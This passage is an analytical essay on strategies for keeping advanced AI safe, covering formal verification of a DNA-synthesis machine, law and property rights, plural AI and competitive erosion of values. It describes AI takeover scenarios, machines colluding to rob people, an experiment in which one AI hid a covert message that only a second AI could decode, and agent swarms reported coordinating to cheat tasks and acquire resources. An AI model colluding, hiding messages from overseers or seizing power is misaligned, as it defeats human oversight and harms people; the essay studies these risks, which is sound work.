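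Omohundro thinks a theorem helps here. He has written that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof. The theorem is narrower than that. Let $T$ be a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and call any structure in which all of them are true a model of $T$. Then

$$T \text{ proves } \varphi \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every model of } T$$

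Suppose $T$ fully describes the DNA machine and its list, but includes nothing about how unlisted sequences affect human cells. In some models of $T$ a particular unlisted sequence is deadly, and in others it is harmless, so $T$ can't prove it harmless even if it is harmless in reality. The proof is missing because the axioms are incomplete, and there may be no flaw for an attacker to exploit. It is more dangerous for $T$ to include the false axiom that only listed sequences can hurt anyone, because there could then be a valid proof of safety for a machine that goes on to kill people.

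Tegmark and Omohundro add that a computer has only finitely many states. The argument therefore holds in principle for an isolated computer, because a prover with a complete description could check every state. However, each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, and 300 bits have more states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof could exist and still be too long for anyone to find. The DNA machine also isn't isolated, since it takes orders from people and releases molecules into the world.

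On an idealised computer with unlimited memory, a program can be safe without any proof that it is. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in $T$ and make a pathogen only if it finds one. If $T$ is consistent, the program never makes one. But if $T$ is also strong enough for arithmetic, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program is safe. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents.

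Omohundro responds to results like these by arguing that engineers don't need to verify every program, because they can design systems to make proofs easy. A gatekeeper can reject whatever it can't prove safe, though it will reject some useful programs too. That seems right, and it means he doesn't need the completeness theorem. The better argument for proofs is that anyone can check them.

### Getting knowledge out of the network

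Tegmark and Omohundro didn't expect powerful provable systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify easily. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using networks to learn and then having them write what they have learned as ordinary code. He calls this "vericoding". A person writes a specification, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker that can be as short as 300 lines of Python confirms the proof.

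In his team's tests, AI systems succeeded at the whole task 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When a person supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI has become much better at proving theorems since he reported these figures in November 2025, so they probably understate what is possible now. But the tests only measure whether a program meets its specification, so an AI could score 100% even if the specifications left out something important.

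Vericoding could plausibly produce the DNA machine's control program, but it is less clear whether it could extract a network's ability to recognise a dangerous sequence that isn't on any list. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can write down a larger fraction of what they know, since people can turn some of their knowledge into code and cats can't. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that he helped to write, illustrates the limits with a physicist who could program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. If spotting a dangerous sequence is more like recognising a face, the most useful knowledge would stay in the network.

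In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worried that an AI might not be able to explain its own knowledge this well until it was an AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. As an alternative, they proposed having a second AI examine the first one's network and work out what it had learned.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of the 2023 and 2024 proposals in 2024, and Omohundro answered it at length. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, which gave them assurance about bugs in the program but not about the landing as a whole. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

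He thinks biology is much worse, because the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body, perhaps over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

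Dickson also doubts that anyone could write down all the relevant harms. A DNA sequence could encode a virus, or it could do damage if inserted into a person's cells. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and it isn't obvious whether a rule against misinformation should cover it.

Dickson concludes that engineers can offer only estimates about physical systems, and that the strong proofs advocates hope for are out of reach in the near term. One supporter objected that the 2024 framework is meant to limit the probability of failure, not to guarantee that it is zero. Dickson replied that against a determined adversary, only a limit very close to zero would be interesting. His point holds for the DNA machine, because if each malicious order has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who places 100 of them has a 63% chance of success. The limit itself could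 also be wrong, because it rests on uncertain biology.

### Omohundro's coarser limits

Omohundro agreed that AI couldn't yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence was harmful, and said he wanted something much simpler. A governing body would approve sequences and attach a cryptographic signature, a code that nobody without its secret key can produce. The machine would have to satisfy

$$\text{make}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \text{signed}(x)$$

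Hardware that detected tampering would erase its own keys. The list rule lets the machine make a new pathogen that nobody has thought to forbid. The signature rule closes this gap by allowing only approved sequences, though a new medicine also has to wait for approval. The proof doesn't need a model of the human body, but the officials who approve sequences still have to understand biology, and they can be mistaken, slow or corrupt.

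He also denied that proving something about a physical system requires simulating it. For example, a weight on an ideal spring of stiffness $k$ has constant total energy $E$, so it never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point. Proving this doesn't require calculating the weight's position at any particular time. Dickson's claim about complete simulation is therefore too strong as a general rule, though another participant doubted that anything so simple exists for complex minds built from neural networks.

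Omohundro and a critic disagreed more sharply about bridges. Omohundro observed that engineers' design rules already produce bridges that stand for centuries, and suggested writing the rules formally and checking every design against them. The critic replied that he could follow the rules and still deliberately build a bridge that collapsed. The rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up, and an AI that didn't would search for loopholes. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice probably wouldn't survive powerful adversaries, and said this was why a higher standard was needed.

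The critic's point seems to be the most serious in the exchange, because it doesn't depend on how complicated biology is. The signature rule is less vulnerable to it than bridge design, since there are fewer ways around the rule. An attacker has to forge a signature, tamper with the machine or get a bad sequence approved. Tampering might begin in the factory, as in the malicious chip design Tegmark and Omohundro describe, where a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden component until it gives an attacker access. Dickson argues that buyers can't easily confirm that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, and that any such guarantee would require intensive, continuous inspection.

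The 2023 paper does call for designs that are provably safe for humans, though a commenter accused Dickson of attacking claims that nobody had made. Dickson's objections to such designs are strong, but they are much weaker when applied to a machine that only checks signatures.

### The approach in 2026

Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the forecast was correct. Dickson had never expected proving to be the main obstacle. He thought AI would help much less with modelling the world and writing specifications, and these still look like the hard parts.

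*The Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as providing a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It suggests verifying AI-written code, the software around an AI system, and containment measures. But its contributors judged in 2025 that such techniques could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

To make learned world models easier to verify, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic version of its model that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error that some such simplifications introduce. These measurements could help quantify part of $\epsilon$, although estimates from familiar conditions might not hold when someone deliberately creates unfamiliar ones.

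Good predictions aren't enough to ensure safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates itself. Britain still publicly funds this research, although in August 2026 the funding agency ARIA moved the area Dalrymple set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) into a broader one.

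### Whether anyone can specify human values

Nobody has anything close to the complete account of human wants at the top of the specification scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues do offer a formal definition of harm. Suppose an action led to outcome $o$, and a different action would have led to $o'$. If $u$ measures how good an outcome is and $d$ is the level that people would normally expect, the action caused harm when

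$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

Suppose a hospital orders a sequence for a new vaccine, the DNA machine refuses, and a patient falls ill. Under this definition, the refusal caused harm if patients can normally expect the vaccines their doctors order, but not if they normally expect to live without the new vaccine, because the patient is then no worse off than expected. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose $u$ and $d$, and most of the moral disagreement is about those choices. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition just a starting point.

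A machine might learn $u$ by watching what people do, but different values can produce the same behaviour. Someone who always pays for express delivery might be impatient, or might have an impatient boss. For most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not resolve this ambiguity. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that one person's preferences can change, depend on context and contradict each other, and calls disagreement between people "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". It suggests managing the disagreement by means that people already accept, such as voting. A proof could then establish that a machine obeys the result of a vote, which is much easier to specify than doing what is good.

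Complexity is another obstacle. One specialist in verifying large systems warns that a proof may have to deal with every pair of concerns in a specification, because each can interfere with the others. Twenty concerns make 190 pairs, and a thousand make almost 500,000. He would prefer to leave humans out of the top-level specification, since human values didn't evolve to be easy to express in code. AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, but people would still have to decide which result they wanted.

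Specifying narrow harms is far easier and requires much less agreement. The depositors who disagreed about churches and casinos would presumably both want a machine that can't make smallpox. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly recommend starting with computer security, where a rule such as "no access without valid credentials" is easy to write, before anyone knows how to formalise "don't harm humans". Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. This avoids some of the danger of maximising a slightly wrong measure of value, though an AI with other aims might still look for ways around the specification.

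Such proofs would mainly help keep people alive. They would do little to fix the content of human values or protect the process by which people revise them. Every synthesis machine could obey the signature rule while one company owned them all, charged whatever it liked and refused to serve its critics. People could lose their incomes and their influence over government without any machine breaking its specification. More proofs could rule out particular abuses, but someone would have to foresee each abuse and have the power to insist on a rule against it.

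## The argument for law, property and divided power

Unlike a proof, a court can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, because victims can seek a remedy afterwards. Hanson thinks this kind of protection matters more than whether powerful machines share human values, though his argument depends on the machines needing law themselves.

### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, easily killed and without values of their own. Experts he met at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, would accept far more capable robots, but most agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

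He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they knew, cheap goods that they liked, employers who valued their skills and little danger of robbery. They wouldn't look for a country where the people were short and sickly, or choose one by its citizens' answers to a survey about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about employers but just as much about robbery.

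While machines are about as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once they are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees, with few useful skills and an income from what they own. He expects people to do well if the machines use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves. Robbing people would then mean breaking a law that every machine relies on to protect its own property. If the machines had a separate law for people, they could abolish it at much less risk to themselves.

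Hanson gives values a small role. Newcomers who love hiking crowd the trails, and those who share the residents' taste in food lead shops to stock more of it, but he expects peace and productivity to matter far more than either effect.

Retirees can look at a country's record before they move there, and they can leave if its laws get worse. People may have neither advantage in a society run by machines, because nobody can look up its record and there may be nowhere else to go.

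One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would stop at law, since engineers who could make a machine value obedience to the law could presumably give it other values too. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, answered that outsiders can check compliance with rules much more easily than they can check values. Inspectors can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers the toilet breaks that the law requires, but they could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by society's standards. That judgment would be harder still if they were inspecting a machine cleverer than themselves. Grace accepted that a machine that wanted people to flourish would be better than one that merely traded with them. She also thought values might matter most if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say.

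Legal scholars have mostly treated law as a way to penalise AI systems for bad behaviour, but Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks it could also teach them to behave well. Statutes and court decisions record centuries of thought about how one person should act for another, and AI systems can learn from them. In his example, an assistant has to book a hotel room on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the best room nearby costs $1,000. It would learn from agency law to put the customer's interests ahead of the developer's commission, and from criminal law not to blackmail the hotelier for a discount. If this training worked, the assistant would behave well even when nobody could catch it. It would then have something very like good values, and whoever relied on it would still need to know whether the training had worked.

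### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Miller presented his version of the argument in a 2018 talk, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*. In their Foresight Institute chapter, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that civilisation is already superintelligent because it combines the problem-solving abilities of people and organisations. They also consider it aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. They would rather extend this arrangement to new machines than replace it with a single machine built to have the right goals.

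Duettmann (2024) argues in *Gaming the Future* that a society that relies on voluntary exchange should gradually move in a "Pareto-preferred" direction, meaning that at least one person becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. This is because people mostly agree to exchanges they expect to benefit from, judging the benefit by their own standards.

Part of this argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek later used the phrase "fatal conceit" for the belief that planners could design something better. Miller and his co-authors apply the phrase to anyone who hopes to design in detail an intelligent system that works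 better than a framework for cooperation.

The economist Glen Weyl also regards governments, religions and companies as superintelligences. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he cites Kaizen, a system Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which made them better at improving their own part of it. This only partly fits Hayek's argument, since someone at the centre had to judge which information was worth sharing.

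Hayek was also writing about human planners. A machine that could read every sensor and invoice in the economy would have much more of the knowledge he thought planners lacked. It would still have to predict what other machines were planning, which might be as hard as it is for a ministry to predict people. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect that no single machine will run everything efficiently, but it doesn't rule out one seizing control and running things badly.

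Miller's side draws on James Madison to address the problem of power. Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". On their reading, he saw large human institutions as something like superintelligences and was terrified that they would not serve the people under them. The US Constitution therefore gives each official limited power and sets institutions against one another. This design sacrifices speed to reduce the risk of tyranny, and they believe it has worked well enough to copy.

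In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller concedes that large institutions were mostly tools of terrible oppression until a few hundred years ago. He credits the improvement to inventions such as democracy, the separation of powers, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. All of these divide power and set rules for how the parts may work together.

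His concession makes it harder to call civilisation aligned with people. It has been so for only a small part of its history, and mainly for people who could refuse a bad bargain. Voluntary exchange can also hurt bystanders. When a factory sells cheap red paint and pollutes a river, the buyer and seller gain but the fishermen downstream lose. Miller and his co-authors explain human cruelty to animals by the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Animals could neither bargain nor retaliate, and people may one day be in the same position with machines. Miller and his co-authors reply that people, unlike animals, have a chance to set boundaries beforehand, because they are building the machines.

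### Why the strong would keep the law

Grace at first thought Hanson was probably wrong. Suppose a machine could use someone's land to produce goods worth $V$, that taking the land would cost it $C$, and that the owner could produce goods worth $H$. The machine has a reason to take the land when

$$V - C > H$$

For example, if $V$ is 100, $C$ is 10 and $H$ is 5, the machine gains by taking it. Better machines would raise $V$ and probably lower $C$, so the incentive to take it should grow.

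Then she noticed that this calculation involves only one machine and one person. Law works because a very large group commits in advance to defending anyone who is attacked, so $C$ has to include punishment by everyone else. To rob people, a machine would need to persuade most of the others to join in. Each one it approached could report the plot, and would face punishment for keeping quiet. Recruiting more machines would also make the rest more likely to find out.

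Grace's other reason is that seizing people's property would set a precedent. Suppose that people own 1% of the world's wealth and that many machines own the rest in equal shares. If the machines seized everything people had and divided it equally, each would become about 1% richer. But they would also show that a majority can rob a minority with impunity. If each machine then faced a 2% chance of losing everything in a later seizure, the first one would leave it worse off on average, whereas a 0.5% chance would still leave it better off.

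The outcome therefore depends on whether machines see a raid on people as a precedent for raids on one another or as a special case. A clear line between people and machines makes a raid easier to organise, because each machine expects the others to take its side. It also makes the raid less alarming to the machines afterwards, because no similar line divides them. Grace concluded that people would be safer among many kinds of machines and human-machine combinations, with trade and friendship between them. She thought it would be terrible to begin with separate laws for people and machines.

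She also asked how much of the present peace is due to human nature. Most people would refuse to rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, and machines might not share that compassion. To separate the effect of law from that of compassion, she considered groups that many people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She believed law usually protects even these groups to some extent, but said she hadn't looked into it extensively.

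Both of her reasons fail if one machine has more power than everyone else combined, because that machine is already a majority by itself. Miller and his co-authors set the limit lower, warning that the general expectation of voluntary dealing could collapse once the largest member is nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. With thousands of machines of similar strength, though, people's weakness might not matter much.

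The machines might also have a motive unrelated to human property. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that AIs might kill people to stop them from building competing AIs. The gain from attacking people could then be far more than 1%, and machines that disagreed about everything else might share this motive.

### What people would have to trade

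The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein looked for a reason for peace that doesn't depend on goodwill. In 2024 they modelled people and AIs with conflicting goals and found that, by default, each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other. They proposed giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. The two sides could then make many small deals over a long period, and war would put the later deals at risk. Salib and Goldstein defend these economic rights for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, such as the law gives some animals, would do little to prevent conflict.

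A repeated game shows when this works. Suppose a machine earns $R$ in every round in which it and its human partners keep their agreements. It can earn a larger amount $T$ by cheating once, after which nobody deals with it again and it earns only $P$ a round. Let $\delta$ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, which depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. Keeping its agreements is at least as good as cheating when

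$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, so a machine that gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one will cooperate. If people have little left to offer and $R$ falls to 1.2, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the machine will cooperate only if it is very patient and almost certain that the relationship will continue.

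Changing $P$ matters even more. This table keeps $T$ at 5.

| Situation | $R$ | $P$ | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have plenty to trade | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People have little to trade | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| People have little to trade, but other machines punish cheats | 1.2 | −10 | about 0.25 |
| People have little to trade, and the machine does better without them | 1.2 | 2 | impossible, since the formula gives 1.27 |

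Hanson has the third situation in mind, in which people can be almost useless and still be safe, provided that other machines punish anyone who robs them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, expects the fourth by default. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicts that superintelligent machines will take over because they can pursue their goals better without people, not out of hatred. A machine's patience does not protect people in this situation, because a machine that cares more about the future has more to gain from getting rid of them now.

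Salib thinks people will remain useful for longer than most forecasters assume. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which does every job better than people do. Its chips are scarce, and a chip that steers a maintenance robot can't look for primes. The AI may therefore prefer to have people look after its servers and give them something it can easily make in return, such as a vaccine. People are worse at both jobs but give up less by doing the maintenance, which economists call comparative advantage.

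A critic replied that an AI can copy itself onto a new chip when it needs another worker. If a chip and a robot together cost $1 a day to run, the AI won't pay a person more than $1 a day for the same work, which is too little to live on. Comparative advantage means a person is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may not buy enough food. Salib accepted that nothing is guaranteed and that much depends on which resource is scarce. People might be doomed if covering the Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way to power machines, but they might be fine if fusion reactors in space cost almost as little. In that case, even if machines owned nearly everything, people could be like South Korea, which grew rich while trading with a much larger American economy.

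The same critic worried that property rights would just give a hostile AI time to collect resources until it could safely attack. The threshold formula supports this worry. If both sides expect $R$ to fall, a machine can keep its agreements today and plan to break them later. People who foresee this have a reason to strike first, so trade might only postpone war. Preventing war requires something other than human labour to keep cheating unprofitable, which again means punishment by other machines.

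### How independent the checks are

Miller wants the small players in his framework to have many kinds of minds. If one tried to take over, the others would resist. How much safety this adds depends on whether the others could all fail together.

Suppose five separate checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous act. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

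or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all five. The total becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.01001$$

This is about 1%, a thousand times the first figure. Adding fifty more checks with the same weakness would leave it at 1%, while halving the chance of the common cause would cut it to about 0.5%.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, hopes that AI developers will use their systems to check one another's. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that several competing laboratories are much less risky than one, and that models anyone can download make a monopoly less likely still. More laboratories provide more checks, but their models may share blind spots if they all train similar networks on much the same text. A million copies of one model might be little better as a check than a single copy.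 Variety in how the models are built probably matters more than how many there are.

Software is another shared weakness, because machines that monitor one another could all fall to the same attack if they run the same flawed operating system. Miller proposes using seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof that it works correctly. His version of divided power therefore depends partly on formal guarantees about software, though not about values.

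The failures could also be deliberate. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment in which Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon, which meant nothing to human observers. A second AI read the reply, worked out the warning and changed its investment advice. Two auditors who could communicate secretly like this in front of a judge would be far less useful than two independent ones.

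### A coalition without people

Yudkowsky and Miller discussed this problem in their 2025 conversation, which Peterson moderated. According to Lifeboat Foundation's published list of topics, they spent about half an hour on coalitions, the exclusion of humans and the leverage needed to join. They also discussed the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. The team played far better than most of its members could have alone, but it lost. Miller can use the game to show that organisation makes a group cleverer, while Yudkowsky can use it to show that one superior mind can still beat an organised group.

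The coalition objection is that even in Miller's world of many machines, the machines might have no reason to keep people in it. They might be able to trust one another in ways that people can't take part in. The notes to the conversation link to a 2014 paper, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, about programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

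Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let $A$ mean that the first program cooperates and $B$ that the second does, so that

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B \quad\text{and}\quad B \leftrightarrow \Box A$$

where $\Box$ again means "it is provable that". If someone could prove that both cooperate, then $\Box A$ and $\Box B$ would hold, so both would in fact cooperate. The programs can prove this themselves, so they can prove $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove $A \wedge B$, and both cooperate. The theorem that stopped a machine from trusting its successor here lets two machines trust each other, with no court and no second round. A person has no source code to show, so neither program could prove anything about what that person would do, and both would cheat.

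Binding promises would also undermine Grace's point about precedent. In her argument, a machine refuses to join a raid because it might be the next victim. If the machines could prove to one another that they would rob only people, the 2% chance of being next would fall to almost nothing, and the 1% gain would be worth taking. This is probably Yudkowsky's best reply to Miller. Miller and his co-authors themselves warn that AIs might "out-cooperate" humans through a greater ability to make binding commitments.

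There is some evidence that AIs will work together against human rules. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post written a year after the book, describes swarms of AI agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. But this coordination began inside one company, OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence about AIs that belong to rivals and have different goals.

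Miller's side has a good answer too. Today's neural networks can't make promises of this kind, because nobody can yet prove what they will do. If such proofs become possible, people can demand them before giving a machine property or power. People could also use transparent programs as their representatives. In an example from the chapter, Alice and Bob each have a program that releases their share of some joint work once the other's share arrives, and each can inspect the other's code beforehand. Someone with such a representative could join a coalition based on proofs, but this would help only if they still had something to offer the coalition or could harm it by staying out.

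### Whether a ban would bring a singleton closer

Yudkowsky would avoid the whole problem with a ban. According to Foresight Institute Radio's summary, he and Miller start from similar premises but reach opposite conclusions. Miller expects a ban to make a singleton more likely, and his earlier talk helps explain why. In it, he said that secrecy about dangerous ideas works only briefly, because anyone with enough problem-solving ability can rediscover them, and that open-source models are already outside most controls. On that view, a ban would stop the developers who obeyed it and leave the work to a few who didn't. The first of those to succeed would have fewer rivals to hold it in check.

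A ban could have that effect and still make a singleton less likely overall. Suppose that without a ban there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next 20 years, and a 30% chance that it then becomes a singleton. The overall chance of a singleton is 27%. Suppose a ban lowers the chance that someone builds superintelligence to 30%, but raises the chance that it then becomes a singleton to 80%, because whoever breaks the ban has few rivals. The overall chance is then 24%, slightly lower than without the ban. If the ban is less effective and the chance that someone builds superintelligence only falls to 40%, the overall chance is 32%, and Miller is right. These numbers are invented, but they show that the two men could agree about what happens when someone breaks a ban and still disagree about whether to have one.

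Enforcement might create another kind of singleton. A body that could search every data centre in the world would have some of the powers that Miller fears, even if it never built an AI. Naam similarly complains that the proposed remedies for dangerous AI are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict access, because plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being.

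The best reply for Yudkowsky's side is that the two dangers are unequal. MIRI lists mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks of AI in its draft treaty, but judges that humanity could probably survive them. If machines permanently took power from people, nobody could correct the mistake. Miller could answer that a police state with tireless machines enforcing its orders might be just as permanent. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

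A longer transition would help Miller's case. One reader of *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's position, thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years to work with machines close to human ability. Courts and rival companies would have time to respond, although three years is short for either to learn how to restrain machines smarter than they are.

Yudkowsky and Miller also argued about nuclear weapons. A treaty has limited their spread since 1970 without anyone ruling the world, and only nine states have them. This suggests that a ban on AI wouldn't need a singleton to enforce it. But stealing a copy of a trained AI model is far easier than enriching uranium. Training a new model still takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for, but the ban would get harder to enforce as developers learned to train models with fewer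 chips.

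## Whether competition would wear human values away

Even if everyone obeyed the law and courts and treaties kept the peace perfectly, people could still lose much of what they care about through competition. Suppose that caring about something makes a person or a company grow slightly more slowly than its rivals. Over time, those who care about it will make up a smaller and smaller share of the world.

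Hanson described this sort of change in December 2008 without much alarm. *Two Visions of Heritage*, a post in his book with Yudkowsky, treats values as part of what each age inherits from earlier ones. The oldest layer of this inheritance is the design of living cells. Human minds came later, followed by the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition shaped every layer, and beliefs and values came along with useful inventions. Newer layers grow faster, so people switch to them when they can, as hunters once switched to farming. Hanson thought minds might move from brains to computers within a century. People might later build AIs by transferring the contents of those minds into new designs, and values would keep changing throughout.

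Hanson contrasted this with a deliberately dramatic account of Yudkowsky's vision, in which a few geniuses design an AI that works everything out from scratch, takes over the world and loves forever whatever they told it to love. Almost nothing else from history has to survive. Yudkowsky said this didn't represent his views "even poorly". He also thought that if Hanson's future contained nothing that people now value, people should take almost any risk to prevent it. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. His forecast could therefore be correct even if the future it described was very bad.

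### A value that costs one per cent

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that can copy themselves, as software can. Some spend part of their time on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes and music, while others spend everything they have on earning more and making more copies. Unless the jokes and music bring in enough to cover the time spent on them, the second group will make up a growing share of the population. Bostrom also feared that minds might replace their own parts with more efficient ones until nobody conscious was left, and he later compared a world like that to a Disneyland with no children.

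In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes a related problem he calls a multipolar trap, in which competition for one thing rewards anyone who sacrifices another. For example, every shop in a town might close on Sundays because the shopkeepers all value a day of rest. Then one shop opens on Sunday and takes customers from the others. The rest have to open too or lose trade, and soon every shop is open all week and selling about as much as before, though the shopkeepers may all still want a day of rest. Alexander points out that competitors who won't give up the shared value lose their places to less scrupulous ones.

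Bostrom's version, in which the holders of a value become rarer, is easy to calculate. Suppose 99% of agents hold some value, and that holding it reduces their growth factor in each period to 99% of everyone else's. If $x_t$ is the holders' share after $t$ periods, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = 99 \times 0.99^{\,t}$$

The share falls to half when $t = \ln 99 / (-\ln 0.99)$, which is about 457 periods.

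| Periods | Share that holds the value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 200 | 93% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 457 | 50% |
| 600 | 19% |
| 914 | 1% |

The decline is easy to miss at first, since 93% of agents still hold the value after 200 periods. Most agents would hold it for more than four centuries if a period is a year, but for only about nine years if a period is a week, as it could be for machines that can copy themselves weekly.

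The number of holders can grow even as their share falls. If the population of other agents grows by 3% a period, the population of holders still grows by almost 2%, and by the 457th period it is more than 7,000 times its starting size. Whether this outcome is a disaster depends on which meaning of preservation someone has in mind.

The calculation assumes that agents pass the value on unchanged and that the disadvantage it brings stays the same. A sufficiently patient agent that values leisure could avoid the disadvantage by working as hard as its rivals now and planning to take its leisure later. It would still value leisure but might never take any.

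*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil to *Meditations on Moloch*, argues that the original essay is too pessimistic because it assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That could well be enough to keep the shops closed, if customers dislike seeing one shopkeeper cheat the others. It is less reassuring over hundreds of generations, because a little unselfishness is itself a value that may put people at a competitive disadvantage.

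### What would stop the decline

Redistribution would stop the holders' share from shrinking. If the percentages in the example are shares of wealth, transferring 0.99% of the non-holders' wealth to the holders in each period keeps the holders at 99% forever. This is only about 0.01% of all wealth, because the non-holders have so little. If the holders wait until their share has fallen to half, keeping it there takes 0.25% of all wealth in each period, about 25 times as much. Redistribution also requires a collector that the non-holders can't escape.

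Enforced norms could preserve a value without a tax collector. Suppose the value's holders refuse to deal with anyone who abandons it, and that this would reduce an outcast's growth by 2% if everyone took part, and by proportionately less if fewer did. Abandoning the value raises an agent's growth by about 1%, so an agent who abandons it loses overall while more than half of agents enforce the norm. If fewer than half enforce it, agents gain by abandoning the value and the norm collapses. Such a norm therefore has to be in place while the value is still popular.

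In 2004, Bostrom proposed a singleton as the remedy. It could restrain the fastest-growing agents everywhere at once. Alexander considered an authoritarian society that protected its values by force, but thought it would probably lose to foreign rivals without those constraints. He hoped for what he called a Gardener, an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to defeat the competition.

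A norm could itself become a singleton. Bostrom counts a single self-enforcing moral code as a possible singleton if it spreads everywhere and requires agents to favour others who follow it. The boycott in the example would be such a code if the whole world adopted it. It would then be hard to change, even though nobody would be in charge of it.

### When economies and states stop needing people

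Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so neglecting people too badly would harm the systems themselves. AI could end that dependence, which would also weaken deliberate steering.

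This could happen without any AI seizing power or even disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society could drift away from human interests while every AI system follows its specification, so proving that each one does wouldn't prevent the drift.

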